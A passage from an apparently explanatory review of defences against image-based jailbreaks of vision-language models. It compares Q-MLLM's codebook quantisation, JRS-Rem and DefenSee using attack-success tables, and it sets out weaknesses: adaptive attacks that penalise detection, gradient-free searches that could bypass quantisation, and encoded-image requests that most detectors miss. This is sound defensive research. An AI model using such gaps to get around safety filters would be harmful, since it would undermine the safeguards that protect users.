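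Wei and colleagues tested their defence against an adaptive attack, which the CIDER paper did not do and the JailGuard paper did not do for images. The attacker had full access to the model, the jailbreak directions and the threshold, and penalised images that would trigger the correction. The best version of this attack succeeded on 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for an attacker who ignored the defence and 79 when there was no defence. This is encouraging, though the attacker could alter only the top quarter of the image and tried only three settings for the penalty.

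Both corrections are reactive and need access to the model's internals. They restore refusals that the language model has already learned, so they depend on how well the provider did the proactive training. Neither paper reports results for its method on a VLGuard-tuned model, which would test whether the two kinds of defence work better together. Newer models may have less to gain. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the Hades attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time without JRS-Rem and 0.9% with it.

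### Building protection into the architecture

Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Q-MLLM*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, change how the image enters the language model. The aim is to deny attackers the tiny adjustments that images allow and text does not. Q-MLLM replaces the features of each small patch of the image with the nearest entry in a codebook of 16,000 stored vectors:

H̃ⱼ = e_k, where k = argminᵢ ‖Hⱼ − eᵢ‖²

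Hⱼ stands for the features of patch j, and eᵢ for entry i in the codebook. A pixel change affects a patch only if it is large enough to make a different entry the nearest one.

The model also assigns the whole image to one of 128 further codes. The developers use a small set of labelled pictures to find the codes that mostly correspond to weapons, pornography or other unwanted content, and the system refuses any image assigned one of those codes. Q-MLLM therefore combines a proactive defence, the codebooks trained into the model, with a reactive one, the refusal check on each incoming image.

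| Test | LLaVA-1.5, attacks stopped | Q-MLLM-7B, attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, no limit on pixel changes | 26.2% | 100% |
| VAA, no limit on pixel changes | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 96.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8% | 96.5% |
| Harmful photographs, average | 1.0% | 75.9% |

The system also wrongly refused 3.6% of neutral images. Answering took about 5% longer than with LLaVA-1.5, and the MM-Vet score fell from 29.2 to 27.9. A developer has to retrain the model to add the codebooks, so a company that uses someone else's VLM cannot use this defence.

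The abstract's claim of perfect defence against jailbreaks "except in one arguable case" holds only for the optimisation-based attacks. The exception is a VAA request that the model also answered without an image. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench attacks sometimes succeeded even though the model refused all the same requests as text, so the images were still helping the attacks.

The perfect ImgJP result should also be treated with caution. Zhao and colleagues attribute it largely to the codebooks interrupting the gradients, and they show an attacker's search stalling after about 250 steps. Athalye and colleagues got past most of the defences that worked this way, including thermometer encoding, which also replaced continuous values with discrete ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness against searches that need no gradients. Rounding the features may still remove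 some harmful changes, but the stalled search is only weak evidence of how many it removes.

### What happens when a layer is removed

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) combines several reactive layers in a pipeline. One module highlights the areas of the image that attract the most and least attention in an image-recognition model, another cuts out the foreground, and a third reads any written words. GPT-4o then describes the highlighted and cut-out versions. The protected model receives these descriptions, the written words and the user's request, with an instruction to refuse if they could lead to harm.

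The paper calls this last step a cross-modal consistency check, but it tests whether the image and text are harmful together, not whether they match. It is closer to a protective prompt with a detailed transcript. To limit over-refusal, the pipeline runs only on inputs that resemble stored harmful examples or differ enough from harmless ones.

On MM-SafetyBench, attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded about 47% of the time with no defence, 8.1% with AdaShield-A and 1.4% with DefenSee. DefenSee wrongly refused 12% of ordinary MM-Vet questions on MiniGPT-4 and 14% on LLaVA. It added about 1.5 seconds to a response time of about five seconds.

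Wang, Fok and Thing also tested the effect of removing each image module in turn, using 1,680 pictures that combine a generated scene with written words. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

| Image modules in use | Attack success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.79% | 30 |
| Without attention areas | 2.26% | 38 |
| Without foreground | 2.26% | 38 |
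| Without written words | 1.90% | 32 |

They take this as a sign that the modules complement one another, but removing any one lets through only two to eight more attacks. Removing the text reader makes little difference even on pictures that contain text, presumably because GPT-4o can read the words in the other two versions. The modules process the same picture and pass on much the same information, so they mostly catch the same attacks. The fall from about half of attacks to 2% is probably due more to GPT-4o's descriptions and the final instruction. Every row of the table includes both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

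### How far the evidence reaches

The table shows which kinds of attack each team used to test its method.

| Method | Kind | Optimisation-based | Generation-based | Encoded-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training with DiffPure | Both | Yes | No | No |
| HiddenDetect | Reactive | No | Yes | No |
| CMRM | Reactive | No | Only in the comparison by Wei and colleagues | No |
| JRS-Rem | Reactive | Yes | Yes | Only with the harmful request left in the text |
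| Q-MLLM | Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| DefenSee | Reactive | No | Yes | No |

JailGuard and CIDER both missed nearly all the disguised requests in OmniSafeBench-MM (last column), so combining them would catch few more of these requests than using either one alone. Adding a layer that decodes the request or checks the answer would be more useful.

Several layers of defence can still share a weakness in commercial systems. In November 2025, researchers reported a 52.8% attack success rate on commercial models with several safeguards. An average success rate for a whole system doesn't show whether its layers fail on the same attacks. Developers could settle this by publishing each layer's result on every test input, including harmless ones. Others could then calculate how much protection each layer adds and how many more harmless inputs it wrongly blocks.
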